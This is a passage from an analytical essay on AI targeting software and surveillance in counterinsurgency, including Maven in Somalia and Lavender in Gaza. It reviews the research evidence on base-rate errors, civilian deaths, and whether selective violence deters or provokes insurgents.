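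Hezbollah went further when its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, told people in southern Lebanon to throw away or bury their smartphones, according to L'Orient Today. In September 2024 Israel blew up thousands of Hezbollah's pagers and walkie-talkies, in which Israeli agents had hidden explosives, and killed Nasrallah later that month. In NPR's *A Hezbollah commander describes battling Israel in Lebanon* (2026), a field commander said the group had stopped importing electronics. It now uses old radios, sends some orders as handwritten notes by motorbike, and splits fighters into units that don't communicate with one another. The drawback is that fighters in one unit don't know what the others are doing. The precautions also don't guarantee safety, since an Israeli missile had wounded the commander the day before he spoke.

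Evasion makes the base-rate problem worse because insurgents try to hide and most other people don't. Suppose nine in ten of the insurgents in the example avoid detection by leaving their phones at home. The software then flags 99 insurgents and the same 9,990 other people. Insurgents make up about 1% of the list, and an insurgent is only about ten times more likely to be on it than a bystander. An army could treat not carrying a phone as suspicious, but it would then flag many old or poor people.

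### Known suspects and unknown ones

Defenders of these systems can reply that the arithmetic applies to searching for unknown enemies, but governments often know whom they want. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept much of this. They write that AI can confirm the identity of someone the state already suspects, but is far less reliable at finding risky people among millions.

In British tests, one face recognition program used by police returned the right person in more than 99% of searches when that person's photo was in the database, according to Biometric Update. In tests of a different program, used on live cameras, about one passer-by in 60,000 wrongly matched a watchlist of 1,000 people, according to Computer Weekly. At that rate, if the government in the example had photos of all 1,000 insurgents, cameras that saw the whole population would wrongly flag about 17 people, compared with 9,990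 in the blind search. With 10,000 names on the list, the rate rises to one in 6,000, or about 167 people. Biometric Update reports that police can also lower the threshold for a match, which increases the errors.

Even when a system correctly matches a person to a name on a list, the name may be there because of a feud or a quota. But a government doesn't need to predict anything to stop known activists from travelling. China's police did this to petitioners, using a list of them and identity-card scanners. The sceptics' argument that AI will pick out the wrong people is therefore much stronger for searches for hidden insurgents than for arrests of people who have already spoken out.

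More data can reduce errors in the harder search too. The NSA's extra examples cut its false-alarm rate by more than 95%. If a second test, also 99% accurate, is applied to the 10,980 people in the example, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, about 980 insurgents and 100 others remain, so 91% of the people left are insurgents. In practice the mistakes are often related. If an insurgent's brother makes calls that look suspicious, his movements will probably look suspicious too, since he visits the same house.

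Analysts could also investigate each name before anyone acts. At one working day per name, 50 analysts could check the whole list in a year. Most governments could afford this, and it is much less work than investigating a million people. The base-rate argument is a very good reason not to kill or arrest someone because of a score, but a much weaker reason not to use scores to decide whom to investigate.

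Careful checks take time, and people are tempted to skip them, as with Maven's targets. Police in the United States say they treat a face match only as a lead. But according to a Washington Post investigation described in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025), officers routinely arrest the software's top match without investigating first.

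## Whether precise tools replace mass violence or add to it

Optimists predict that an army with a software-generated list of targets will stop attacking whole communities, while critics expect it to attack both the people on the list and whole communities. Officers who act on a list without checking it do more harm the longer the list is and the more bystanders they are willing to kill for each name. Evidence from Syria, Pakistan, Somalia and Gaza bears on which view is right, but in Somalia and Gaza commanders loosened their rules on killing civilians at about the time they began using the software, so it is hard to isolate the software's effect.

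### Syria: killings with and without the internet

Syria comes closest to a test in which the government stays the same and only its information varies. Bashar al-Assad's government controlled the country's main internet provider during the civil war that began in 2011. It could leave the network on and spy on users, or shut it down to stop opponents from organising. The political scientist Anita Gohdes argued in her doctoral thesis, *Repression in the digital age*, that a government must choose between these because a shutdown also cuts off information it needs to choose targets.

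To test this, Gohdes needed to know how people had died. Several groups had kept lists of the dead, which together documented 191,369 separate killings from March 2011 to April 2014. She trained a program on labelled examples to sort more than 60,000 records of killings by the government. Mentions of arrest, torture, execution or a body with bound hands suggested a targeted killing, while mentions of shelling, a bomb or a dead child suggested an untargeted one. She then compared the proportions of targeted and untargeted killings in each Syrian province with internet access there.

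*Information Control & State Repression*, a conference talk (Gohdes 2014), gave early results for June 2013 to April 2014. About one in four government killings was targeted where the internet was fully available, compared with fewer than one in ten where there was no internet. *Repression Technology*, the journal article that followed (Gohdes 2020), also found that more access went with more targeted killing, and that areas with little access suffered more indiscriminate campaigns. The direction of the relationship is therefore better established than the two early fractions, which cover only eleven months of the war.

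The government used the two kinds of violence for different purposes. Gohdes writes in a CPH Tech Policy Brief summarising her later book that online surveillance added little where the government had local soldiers and informers. Surveillance was most useful in places the government did not fully control, because it could identify opponents without first recruiting people there. The government's methods included commercial spyware and detaining people to get their Facebook and Twitter passwords.

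A blackout was more useful to the government when it wanted to win back ground. Rebels without phones or internet find it harder to coordinate, and a government about to bombard a district doesn't need to know who lives in each house. The political science site Good Authority reported that killings by the state rose significantly during blackouts, especially where the two sides were fighting directly. The same government could therefore target an activist in one province while shelling another province.

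These results don't prove that information made the government more selective, because the government chose where to cut the network. If generals shut down a suburb's internet to confuse its defenders before bombarding it, shells would kill most of the victims whatever the police could have read online. A government might also cut the network to hide a massacre, as Gohdes thinks Iran's did in November 2019, when it shut down the internet for a week during mass protests.

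Gohdes's categories also describe how people died better than why they were killed. If soldiers pull a man off a bus because of his home town, tie his hands and shoot him, that is indiscriminate violence on Kalyvas's definition, but the record would look like a targeted killing. Many deaths are also missing from every list. Gohdes estimated how many from the overlap between the separate lists, since if they share few names, many of the dead are probably on none of them.

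Even a perfect measure of the targeted share of killings would not settle whether targeted killings replace shelling or add to it, because the share rises in both cases, as in the invented province earlier. Gohdes's finding that areas with little internet access saw more indiscriminate campaigns suggests some replacement, but the government kept up both kinds of killing across the country for years.

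### Pakistan: the same drones under a stricter rule

The rules for CIA drone strikes in Pakistan changed more than the weapon did. President Obama announced in May 2013 that the United States would strike outside declared war zones only if the target posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, capture was infeasible, and officials were nearly certain that they had identified the target and that no civilian would die. The earlier standard of "reasonable certainty" had allowed for civilian deaths. Under it, the CIA had sometimes fired at people because of how they behaved, such as young men doing jumping jacks at what looked like a training camp.

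In *Double Standards*, Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021) estimated how many lives this "near certainty" rule saved. They used the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's database of strikes, which draws on news reports and official statements. They dated the rule from July 2011 because officials who had applied it told them it took effect well before the speech. The table uses the midpoint between the Bureau's low and high estimates of deaths.

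| | Before July 2011 | From July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 263 | 167 |
| Civilians killed | 607 | 90 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Civilians killed per month | 11.9 | 1.7 |
| All people killed per month | 44 | 19 |

Some of this drop might have happened anyway, since the CIA's strikes had been getting more selective for years. Raman and colleagues therefore fitted one trend to the months before July 2011 and another to the months after, and measured the jump between them. They estimate that the rule prevented about 12 civilian deaths a month, or two per strike. They found no similar jump in the number of strikes or in the number of militants killed.

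They also simulated how many civilians the later strikes would have killed under the old standard, by drawing death tolls at random from earlier strikes that Obama had approved. On this estimate, the rule saved about 320 civilians. Since 90 civilians died, the rule would have cut civilian deaths by nearly four-fifths without any new weapon.

The evidence for these numbers is weaker than it looks. Raman and colleagues chose July 2011 partly because a statistical search found that deaths fell sharply around then, and a test for a fall at a date chosen this way will usually find one. In the most cautious version of their calculation, a change as large as 12 deaths a month would appear about 7% of the time even if the rule had done nothing, which just misses the usual 5% threshold. With four years of data on each side of July 2011, the estimate shrinks to 8.5 deaths a month and the probability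 rises to 14%. The paper also gives the total number of strikes as 351 in one place and 430 in another.

Other factors may have reduced deaths too. By 2011 the CIA had killed many of the most dangerous leaders, and the remaining fighters may have learned to keep away from crowds. Earlier researchers gave more credit to better drone technology. Raman and colleagues reply that better technology doesn't protect civilians if the rules still let officials accept their deaths.

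Zenko (2015), in *Obama's Drone Strikes Reforms Don't Apply to 46 Percent*, pointed out that the 2013 guidance did not cover CIA strikes in Pakistan, where the agency could still target people it had not identified and who posed no imminent threat. These exceptions concerned targeting, so the CIA may still have applied the requirement about civilian deaths. Zenko counted one civilian among the 265 people killed in Pakistan in the two years after Obama's 2013 speech. But if the CIA did not always know whom it was killing, reporters were unlikely to know either, and some of the other 264 may have been civilians.

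Even with these doubts, the totals are hard to explain by technology alone. The CIA flew much the same drones in 2012 as in 2010, yet civilian deaths per strike fell by about three-quarters between the two periods.

Strict rules can put a government's own soldiers at greater risk, which helps explain why governments drop them. Raman and colleagues write that General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, introduced an award for "courageous restraint". More civilians survived but more American soldiers died, and the initiative soon collapsed. Governments also choose where a rule applies. When the United States began bombing the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, a White House spokesperson said the near-certainty rule applied only "outside areas of active hostilities", Airwars reported. A president could therefore lift the rule in a place by classifying it as an area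 of active hostilities.

### Somalia: Maven arrives as the rules loosen

In 2017 President Trump gave that label to part of Somalia, where American forces had been fighting al-Shabaab insurgents for about a decade. That December, according to Manson's book, the US military brought Project Maven's software to Baledogle airbase. Shabibi (2026), in an Intercept and Airwars investigation titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compared the two years on either side of the software's arrival.

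| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 extra deaths came from the larger number of strikes, and about 19 from the higher death rate per strike. Critics of the hopeful view feared that more strikes would mean more deaths, but they usually assume that each strike gets safer, which did not happen here.

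The change in the rules could account for the whole increase in deaths per strike in Somalia. Before 2017, commanders there needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The Trump administration relaxed that standard, let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and relied more on private contractors. If the estimate from Pakistan is anywhere near right, dropping the near-certainty rule would by itself raise deaths per strike by more than they rose in Somalia.

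The increase in the share of strikes that caused harm might also be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and a gap this large between the two periods would appear about one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed. The rise in the number of strikes is far too large to be due to chance.

The counts are open to dispute. Airwars includes strikes that local sources attribute to the United States as well as those the military admits. According to an analysis carried by Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, these broad criteria help to catch covert American strikes but may also lead to other countries' attacks being counted as American. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007. The minimum for Shabibi's four years alone is higher, at 104, so the comparison presumably includes some strikes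 for which American responsibility is less certain.

People outside the military also don't know which strikes used Maven. Shabibi notes that the number is classified and says that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" without that figure. Manson reports that the first models detected less than 30% of objects correctly in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%, but she gives no figure for Somalia, where engineers had collected much of the training video. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. An army might well test unreliable software where few people would notice its mistakes.

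Palantir told the Intercept and Airwars that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The figures from Somalia do not support this claim, but they do not rule out that the software made strikes a little safer while looser rules made them much more dangerous.

### Gaza: what Lavender reportedly did

Most public information about Israel's use of AI in Gaza comes from the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) draws on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and used AI to generate targets. They said the Lavender system had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. A second system, Habsora, proposes buildings to bomb. According to The Conversation, a third system, Where's Daddy?, tracks the people Lavender has marked and alerts the army when they go home.

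Early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. They did not have to check why the software had listed someone or look at the underlying intelligence, and one officer said the 20 seconds or so spent on each name went to confirming that the target was a man. That check would catch a woman using a militant's phone, but not a man who had the same name as a militant or had inherited a militant's phone.

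Lavender's reported 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 mistakes on a list of 37,000. But the rules on how many bystanders a strike could kill probably led to many more deaths. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that on the war's first day the army had authorised mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in a strike.

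Suppose officers strike ten people on the list, one of them listed by mistake, and each strike kills 15 bystanders. The strikes kill nine militants and 151 others. If the software had not made its mistake, 16 of the 151 would have lived. If the army had allowed only five bystander deaths per strike, 100 would have lived. Real strikes killed varying numbers, but when an army allows this many bystander deaths, better identification can do little to protect civilians.

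The way the army used its information raised the toll further. Officers told Abraham that they often bombed low-ranking men at home because they were easier to find there, and used unguided bombs because they did not want to use expensive ones on unimportant people. An army that knows when a man gets home also knows when he is away from his family, so it could have used the same alerts to spare them. Cheap identification had made thousands of junior militants worth striking, but precise bombs were still scarce. These strikes therefore combined precise selection of targets with imprecise killing, while the hopeful view assumes that both will be precise.

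These killings are therefore hard to classify as selective or indiscriminate. The army chose a particular man for what it believed he had done, which fits the definition of selective violence, but his relatives and neighbours died because of where they were. A researcher would find the campaign highly selective when counting the army's decisions, but might find it mostly indiscriminate when counting deaths.

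### The army's reply and the civilian share

The Israeli army says that people make the decisions, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported, and has described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army's statement did not deny that the system exists. Abraham's sources are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their account. Israel also blames Hamas for fighting from among civilians, which would raise the death toll whatever rules the army followed.

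The two accounts disagree more about the quality of the human check than about the technology. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has formally made the decision. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about an analysis that found Lavender in breach of international humanitarian law, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss how such software affects the way armies select targets.

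Estimates of the share of civilians among the dead in Gaza vary widely. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by that May. Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 dead by the same month, so the named fighters made up 17% of the dead and civilians up to 83%. The true civilian share is probably lower, because the army must have killed some fighters without identifying them. Israeli officials have claimed around 20,000 dead fighters, which would put the civilian share at about 62%. The Israeli army has some of the world's most advanced targeting software, and by either estimate most of the people killed in its campaign were civilians.

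### Software, rules or war aims

In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel argues that the scale of the killing came from what Israel's leaders wanted, and that AI gave them the means. A summary of the article by the Turkish state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), reports an exchange two days into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told the cabinet that the army had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi replied that these were the approved targets, and Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and wanted the buildings flattened.

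On this account, the army then turned to AI systems to find more targets. By the 35th day it had announced 15,000 targets hit, about twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. That is around 430 a day, nearly three times the 2014 rate. But in the first two days the army hit about 750 a day from targets it had already approved. So it could start bombing heavily without new targets, but it needed them to continue because a list of approved targets runs out.

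Halevi's answer suggests that the software contributed by supplying targets faster. The army's procedures required an approved target for each strike, so a slow supply of targets would have limited the bombing as long as officers followed the procedures. Ben Daniel argues that AI removed this limit and made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. If that is right, faster identification of targets made mass violence easier to justify, whereas the hopeful view predicts that it would make mass violence unnecessary.

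An army without such software might have bombed just as much. Netanyahu was apparently willing to bomb without targets, and governments have flattened cities without target lists. It might also have run out of approved targets after a few weeks and slowed down. We can't test this, but the order of events makes it unlikely that the software was the main cause. People demanded more strikes and raised the allowance for civilian deaths in the first days of the war.

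### What would separate the software from the rules

Civilian deaths fell in Pakistan when the rules for strikes became stricter, and rose in Somalia and Gaza when they became looser. The effect of targeting software is harder to judge, because it came into heavy use only where commanders were also loosening the rules. The two may be linked, since a government that wants to strike more has reason both to relax its rules and to buy tools that find targets faster. There is no well-documented case of an army adopting such software while keeping a strict limit on civilian deaths, and such a case would be needed to support the view that precise tools replace mass violence.

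Armies already hold most of the records needed to determine whether precise tools replace mass violence or add to it. For each strike, researchers would need to know whether software proposed or checked the target, which rule applied, who approved the strike, and how many civilians the army expected to kill and later found it had killed. They could then compare strikes with and without software in the same country, in the same months and under the same rule. The comparison would be stronger if some units received the software before others, as happened with police cameras in Chinese counties. Records of the targets that officers rejected would show whether human review has any real effect.

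The US military has recently disclosed less about its strikes. It reported at least 104 in Somalia in 2026 by the start of December, but it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). As a result, the public can count the reported strikes but can't compare them with the military's own view of whom they killed.

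The Pentagon can still produce such assessments when the law requires it. In a report to Congress that became public in August 2026, it accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Airwars had already documented each strike in the Yemen campaign. Congress could require the same report to state which strikes used AI and what rules governed them.

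## Whether selective violence deters insurgents or provokes them

Using software to strike individuals helps a government only if the strikes weaken the insurgency. Optimists assume that shelling a village drives people to the rebels, while killing known rebels frightens others out of joining. Good evidence supports both assumptions, but each has failed in some wars.

### Bombing in Vietnam

Armies tend to bomb places where rebels are strong, so bombed villages would contain more rebels even if the bombs had changed nobody's loyalty. In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) tried to correct for this. They used the US Army's five-point ratings of who controlled each hamlet and looked at hamlets bombed in September 1969, as the student newspaper The Cornell Daily Sun (2011) reported. They matched bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones,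 and also used instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that affected where the bombs fell but could have affected control of the hamlet only through the bombing. With both methods, they found that bombing shifted control towards the Vietcong.

The Newswise press release *Aerial Bombing Can Swell the Ranks of Insurgents* attributes the result to bombing that drove neutral civilians to the enemy side. That may be right, but the ratings measure who controlled a hamlet, not whom its people supported. Bombing could also have helped the Vietcong by driving out local officials or government supporters.

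Dell and Querubin (2016), in *More Bombs, More Shells, More Napalm*, found something closer to an experiment. The American military fed the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy into an algorithm that scored the hamlet from 1 (very insecure) to 5 (very secure). The planners who chose where to bomb saw only the score rounded to a whole number, so a hamlet that scored 2.49 appeared as a 2 and a nearly identical one that scored 2.51 appeared as a 3. Hamlets just below a cut-off were bombed more than those just above it. Since chance largely determined which side a hamlet fell on, later differences between the two groups are probably due to the bombs.

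The bombing made the insurgents more active, both militarily and politically. It also weakened local government and reduced people's involvement in non-communist civic life.

Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. In one region, American forces relied on overwhelming firepower, and in the other they put more effort into winning people over. In the abstract of their full paper, *Nation Building through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin write that firepower "plausibly" increased insurgent attacks and worsened attitudes towards the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. That caution is reasonable because the regions could have differed in other ways. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, they add that they cannot say whether the gentler strategy was better than staying out of the war.

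Together, the two studies are strong evidence that bombing populated areas in Vietnam helped the insurgents. The rating was an early case of computer-guided targeting, but it scored whole communities, so a better algorithm would only have changed which communities the Air Force bombed.

### Shelling in Chechnya

Jason Lyall's *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009) found that Russian shelling reduced insurgent attacks in Chechnya, where Russia was fighting separatist rebels. Russian gunners often fired on villages at irregular times, with little regard to what the rebels there had done. Lyall paired villages that Russia shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it did not shell, and compared how the number of insurgent attacks changed. Attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others. More destructive shelling did not lead to more attacks.

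Lyall's finding that rebel attacks fell after villages were shelled challenges Kalyvas's argument that indiscriminate violence usually backfires, but it doesn't show why attacks fell. Villagers may have pressed the rebels to leave, or the rebels may have moved to a village where they were less likely to be shelled. Lyall's later work on Afghanistan, which Walsh cites, instead found that air strikes were associated with more insurgent violence.

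*Repression Works (just not in moderation)* (Zhukov 2022) offers a theory that could explain why violence deters insurgents in some cases and provokes them in others. It assumes that civilians mostly want to survive, so they support whichever side makes it more dangerous to support its rival. A side with poor information can make up for it by using more violence. Suppose three in four rebel bullets hit a government supporter, while one in four government bullets hits a rebel supporter. The government then has to fire three times as many bullets to hit as many rebel supporters as the rebels hit government supporters. Government violence provokes more rebel violence until it is high enough that the rebels lose people faster than they can recruit. The rebellion then collapses, even if the government has killed more innocent people than the rebels have.

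Zhukov tested this with records from the Russian human rights organisation Memorial, which list 35,130 acts of government violence and 9,451 acts of rebel violence in Chechnya from 2000 to 2012. He counted both by district and month. Russian forces carried out an average of 17 operations per district each month. In the fitted curve, rebel attacks rose from fewer than one after a month with no operations to 18 after a month with 100, then fell to fewer than one after a month with 250. A second model, which allowed a sudden break, put the threshold at 187 operations a month.

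The first half of this pattern is much better supported than the second. Most months had few operations, so the evidence on high levels of violence comes from only a handful of months. The second model predicts 297 rebel attacks for a month just below the threshold, although no district ever had more than 64. Zhukov counts an arrest and an artillery barrage as one operation each, so his count can't separate selective from indiscriminate violence.

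He repeated the analysis for 71 countries, using four databases of conflict events. The rise and fall appeared in 60% to 96% of countries, depending on the database and the model. The amount of violence needed to reach the threshold varied greatly by country, and many governments never came close. A government that lacks the means or the will to reach it gets only the backlash.

With better information, a government should need less violence to suppress a rebellion. If the government in Zhukov's example learned to hit a rebel supporter with two bullets in four, it would need one and a half times as many bullets as the rebels instead of three. Zhukov tested this by comparing countries that had many secret police agencies before the war with the rest. In the curved model, governments with many agencies had to raise their violence to 5.7 standard deviations above their monthly average to suppress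 the rebellion, compared with 11.5 for the others. He accepts that this isn't a rigorous test, since governments don't set up secret police at random. The comparison also covers agencies that relied on informers as well as wiretaps. Still, it is some evidence that well-informed governments can suppress rebellions with less violence.

### Whom civilians blame in Iraq

*Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), by Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro, uses records of where and when violence occurred in Iraq from 2004 to 2009 to study how Iraqis reacted when the American-led coalition or the insurgents killed civilians. Insurgent attacks in an area rose after the coalition killed civilians there and fell after insurgents did. Condra and Shapiro think this is because people punish the side responsible by changing what they tell coalition forces.

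But people did not punish both sides in every area. Attacks didn't fall after insurgents killed civilians in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular, and they didn't rise after the coalition killed civilians in mixed areas. Whether civilian deaths cause a backlash therefore seems to depend on whom people blame and already support, as well as on the number of deaths.

### Fear of drones in Pakistan

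Most of the evidence on selective violence comes from the CIA's drone campaign in Pakistan's tribal areas. In *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, Mir and Moore (2019) compared areas where Pakistan did and did not let American drones fly, before and after the programme began. In the year before, insurgents carried out about 21 attacks a month in the affected area, causing about 100 casualties. The programme was associated with 9 to 13 fewer attacks a month, a drop of roughly half, and 51 to 86 fewer casualties.

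The strikes killed too few people to explain a fall of this size. Mir and Moore attribute much of it to fear, which disrupted the insurgents' movement and communication. In a summary of related research for CISAC, Mir adds that both al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban suffered desertions and shortages of fighters, and were wary of new recruits, who might be spies.

This is the best evidence that selective violence can deter insurgents. But insurgents who could not operate safely under the drones might have attacked elsewhere, which would look like success in a study of the tribal areas. The Pakistani army's ground operations also contributed, as Mir acknowledges, though he thinks they consolidated gains the drones had made.

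Walsh reports that strikes that killed militants were followed by more attacks, especially on poorly defended targets in large cities far from Pakistan's tribal areas, while strikes that killed civilians were not. This is hard to reconcile with the expectation that better aim prevents a backlash. Walsh thinks the militants were trying to show that they could still fight and to punish Pakistan's government for helping the CIA.

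He also thinks the strikes pushed rival groups together. The United States wanted to hit groups that fought in Afghanistan and spare those that the Pakistani military favoured, but it often couldn't tell their members apart. In late 2006 a strike aimed at al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, instead killed members of a local group. Walsh reports that this contributed to the creation of the Pakistani Taliban, an alliance of previously separate groups.

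The threat condition from the villager's example helps explain why. Suppose, for illustration, that drones kill 6% of fighters each year in a group the United States wants to kill, and 5% in a group it wants to spare. Moving to the hostile group adds only one percentage point of risk, and if that group has better hiding places and weapons, the fighter may even be safer there. So even a strike that correctly identifies its victim as a militant can fail to deter if the attacker also hits militants who have done nothing to provoke it.

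### Using the wind as an experiment

Even in Pakistan, it is hard to establish that the drone strikes caused the later attacks. The CIA might have struck because it knew an attack was coming, in which case strikes and attacks would be correlated even if drones provoked nobody. Mahmood and Jetter (2023), in *Gone with the wind*, used wind to address this problem. Drones fly less in strong gusts, and wind in the tribal areas should not otherwise affect terrorism in the rest of Pakistan. If attacks rise after calm days, the extra drone strikes are a plausible cause.

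Mahmood and Jetter applied this to 420 strikes between 2006 and 2016. They estimated that drone strikes caused up to 19% of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan over those years, and more than 3,000 deaths. After strikes, a leading newspaper's articles about drones showed more anger but also more positive emotion, and protests against the United States and internet searches for radical Islamist terms increased.

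The size of the effect is doubtful. In an earlier version, *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes* (2019), Mahmood and Jetter estimated that one strike caused more than four attacks a day for the following week, and that drone strikes caused 16% of all attacks. The two figures are hard to reconcile. Four attacks a day for a week after each of 420 strikes would be nearly 12,000 attacks. If those were 16% of the total, Pakistan would have had about 18 terrorist attacks a day for eleven years.

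The method has a problem too. Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"*, reproduced all the results, and the main ones survived three of their four checks. The fourth compared only days within the same year, and the link between wind and drone strikes became much weaker. The number of strikes varied greatly from year to year, so if some years were also windier than others, wind might partly be a proxy for whatever else changed between them.

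### When a strike kills a leader

*The Wane of Command* (Rigterink 2020) compares drone strikes in Pakistan that killed the leader they targeted with strikes that missed. Whether a strike succeeds is largely luck, since a leader may have just left the house, so groups whose leaders survived show roughly what would have happened to the other groups had their leaders survived too. Press reports described 137 strikes as aimed at leaders. Rigterink kept only the 45 whose targets an independent Stanford project also listed as leaders, because officials tend to exaggerate the importance of people they have killed. Fifteen of the 45 strikes killed their target.

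Groups that lost a leader carried out more attacks over the next six months than groups whose leader escaped. The difference was statistically significant in three of those months, when it ranged from 48% to 70%. Groups whose leader escaped averaged about seven attacks a month, so groups that lost a leader carried out about three to five more attacks in each of those three months.

Rigterink thinks the main cause is leaders' loss of control over their fighters. Leaders often want fewer attacks on civilians than their followers do, because they worry about losing public support. To restrain their fighters, leaders have to talk to them and punish disobedience, and either may reveal where they are. A replacement leader has less authority and more reason to hide. As this theory predicts, attacks on civilians rose after a leader's death, and so did attacks that no group claimed. Groups also appeared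 more likely to splinter. The death of the Pakistani Taliban's leader Hakimullah Mehsud may also have ruined a chance of peace. He was reportedly ready to negotiate when a drone killed him, and his group then split over whether to talk and carried out many more attacks.

There was also some evidence that groups attacked more to show they were still strong. Rigterink found no sign that strikes killing civilians led to more attacks, which agrees with Walsh.

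The result depends heavily on which attacks are counted as al-Qaeda's. Rigterink includes attacks by its branches, 637 in Iraq and 907 by the branch based in Yemen, compared with 30 by the core group. The effect disappears if only the core group and the branch in the Indian subcontinent are included. Counting the other branches is defensible, since leaders in Pakistan did try to give them orders, but the finding then depends on the claim that killing a man in Waziristan, Pakistan, loosened discipline among fighters in Iraq and Yemen.

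Studies of other conflicts also disagree. Walsh summarises research by Patrick Johnston, who found that killing or capturing insurgent leaders reduced later attacks. He also cites Jenna Jordan, who found that small, young and secular groups tended to collapse after losing their leaders, while larger, older ones often survived. Several studies of Israel's targeted killings between 2000 and 2005 found no effect on later Palestinian attacks.

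### Why precise strikes frighten bystanders

These studies all count attacks, but a strike can also affect people who have nothing to do with the insurgency. *Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records* (Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues, 2025) measures this in Yemen, using more than 12 billion records from a phone company with about six million subscribers. Each record shows which tower handled a call or text, so the researchers could follow roughly where each phone went. They studied people who had made a call within fifteen miles of one of 74 American drone strikes between 2010 and 2012.

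On the day of a strike, these people travelled 24% further than usual. About 5% of them, some 4,500 people, left the area and stayed away for at least a day. Half of those who left were back within five days, but about a quarter were still away after a month. That quarter was more than 1,000 people, over two and a half times the number of militants the strikes targeted. Nearly all of those who fled were probably civilians, because 97% went to government-held territory.

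People fled even from strikes with no reported civilian deaths, which made up about 90% of the total. On average, a strike kept about 14 people away for a month, and one that killed ten civilians kept about 41 more away than one that killed none. *Hidden Costs of Precision* (2026), an essay by the same researchers for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, describes a strike on Khanfar Mountain in March 2012 that killed 18 al-Qaeda fighters and no civilians. The strike came just after midnight, and calls from the area rose by 75% within ten minutes. Roughly one in twenty people nearby had left within a day.

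For comparison, Bertolotti and colleagues looked at five other violent events in Yemen, including a bombing at the presidential palace and a gun attack on a police academy. On average, 1.7% of people nearby left, and nobody stayed away for more than a month. The drone strikes displaced about three times as large a share of people, even though the other events killed more people.

The researchers studied only five events, which they chose by hand. The strikes also peaked in 2012, while Yemen's army was fighting to retake territory from al-Qaeda, so some people may have been fleeing the ground war. But the researchers checked that the strikes did not coincide with al-Qaeda attacks or known American ground operations, and found no unusual movement beforehand. The strikes themselves probably made people leave, though the exact share is less certain.

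The researchers favor an explanation they call anticipatory fear. People cannot see the drone and don't know whether it will come back. The same fear that kept insurgents in Pakistan off their phones gave Yemeni villagers a reason to leave.

A precise strike can also seem random to people who live nearby. Like the townspeople in the earlier example of arrests from a software-generated list, they often can't tell why the attackers chose the victim. A villager who sees a car explode on the road may not know who was inside or what they had done. After the CIA began firing at people because of how they behaved, even someone who knew the victims might not have known which of their habits had led to the strike. If the villager concludes that anybody who uses that road could be next, refusing to help al-Qaeda no longer seems to offer protection, but moving away does.

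However, some people living under the drones felt safe. *Precise and Popular* (2022), an article in War on the Rocks, describes a resident of North Waziristan who saw drones overhead for weeks without one firing. He thought they were looking for militants, and said they had spared his village because none lived there. The article's interviewees had less confidence in the programme's early years. Many also hated the Pakistani Taliban, which made them readier to believe that those who died deserved it.

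Fear among bystanders does not prove that a strike creates insurgents. The phone records show where people went and whom they called, but not whether anyone joined al-Qaeda. In a 2018 survey the essay cites, 93% of Yemenis said American foreign policy was bad for their country. By then they had many other reasons to think so, including American support for the Saudi-led bombing that began in 2015.

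### Why the results differ

The studies of Pakistan seem to contradict one another, but they compared different things and counted attacks in different places.

| Study | What it compared | Attacks counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir and Moore | Areas where drones could and could not fly | In the tribal areas | Fewer |
| Walsh | Periods after strikes that did and did not kill militants | Across Pakistan, including large cities | More, especially in cities |
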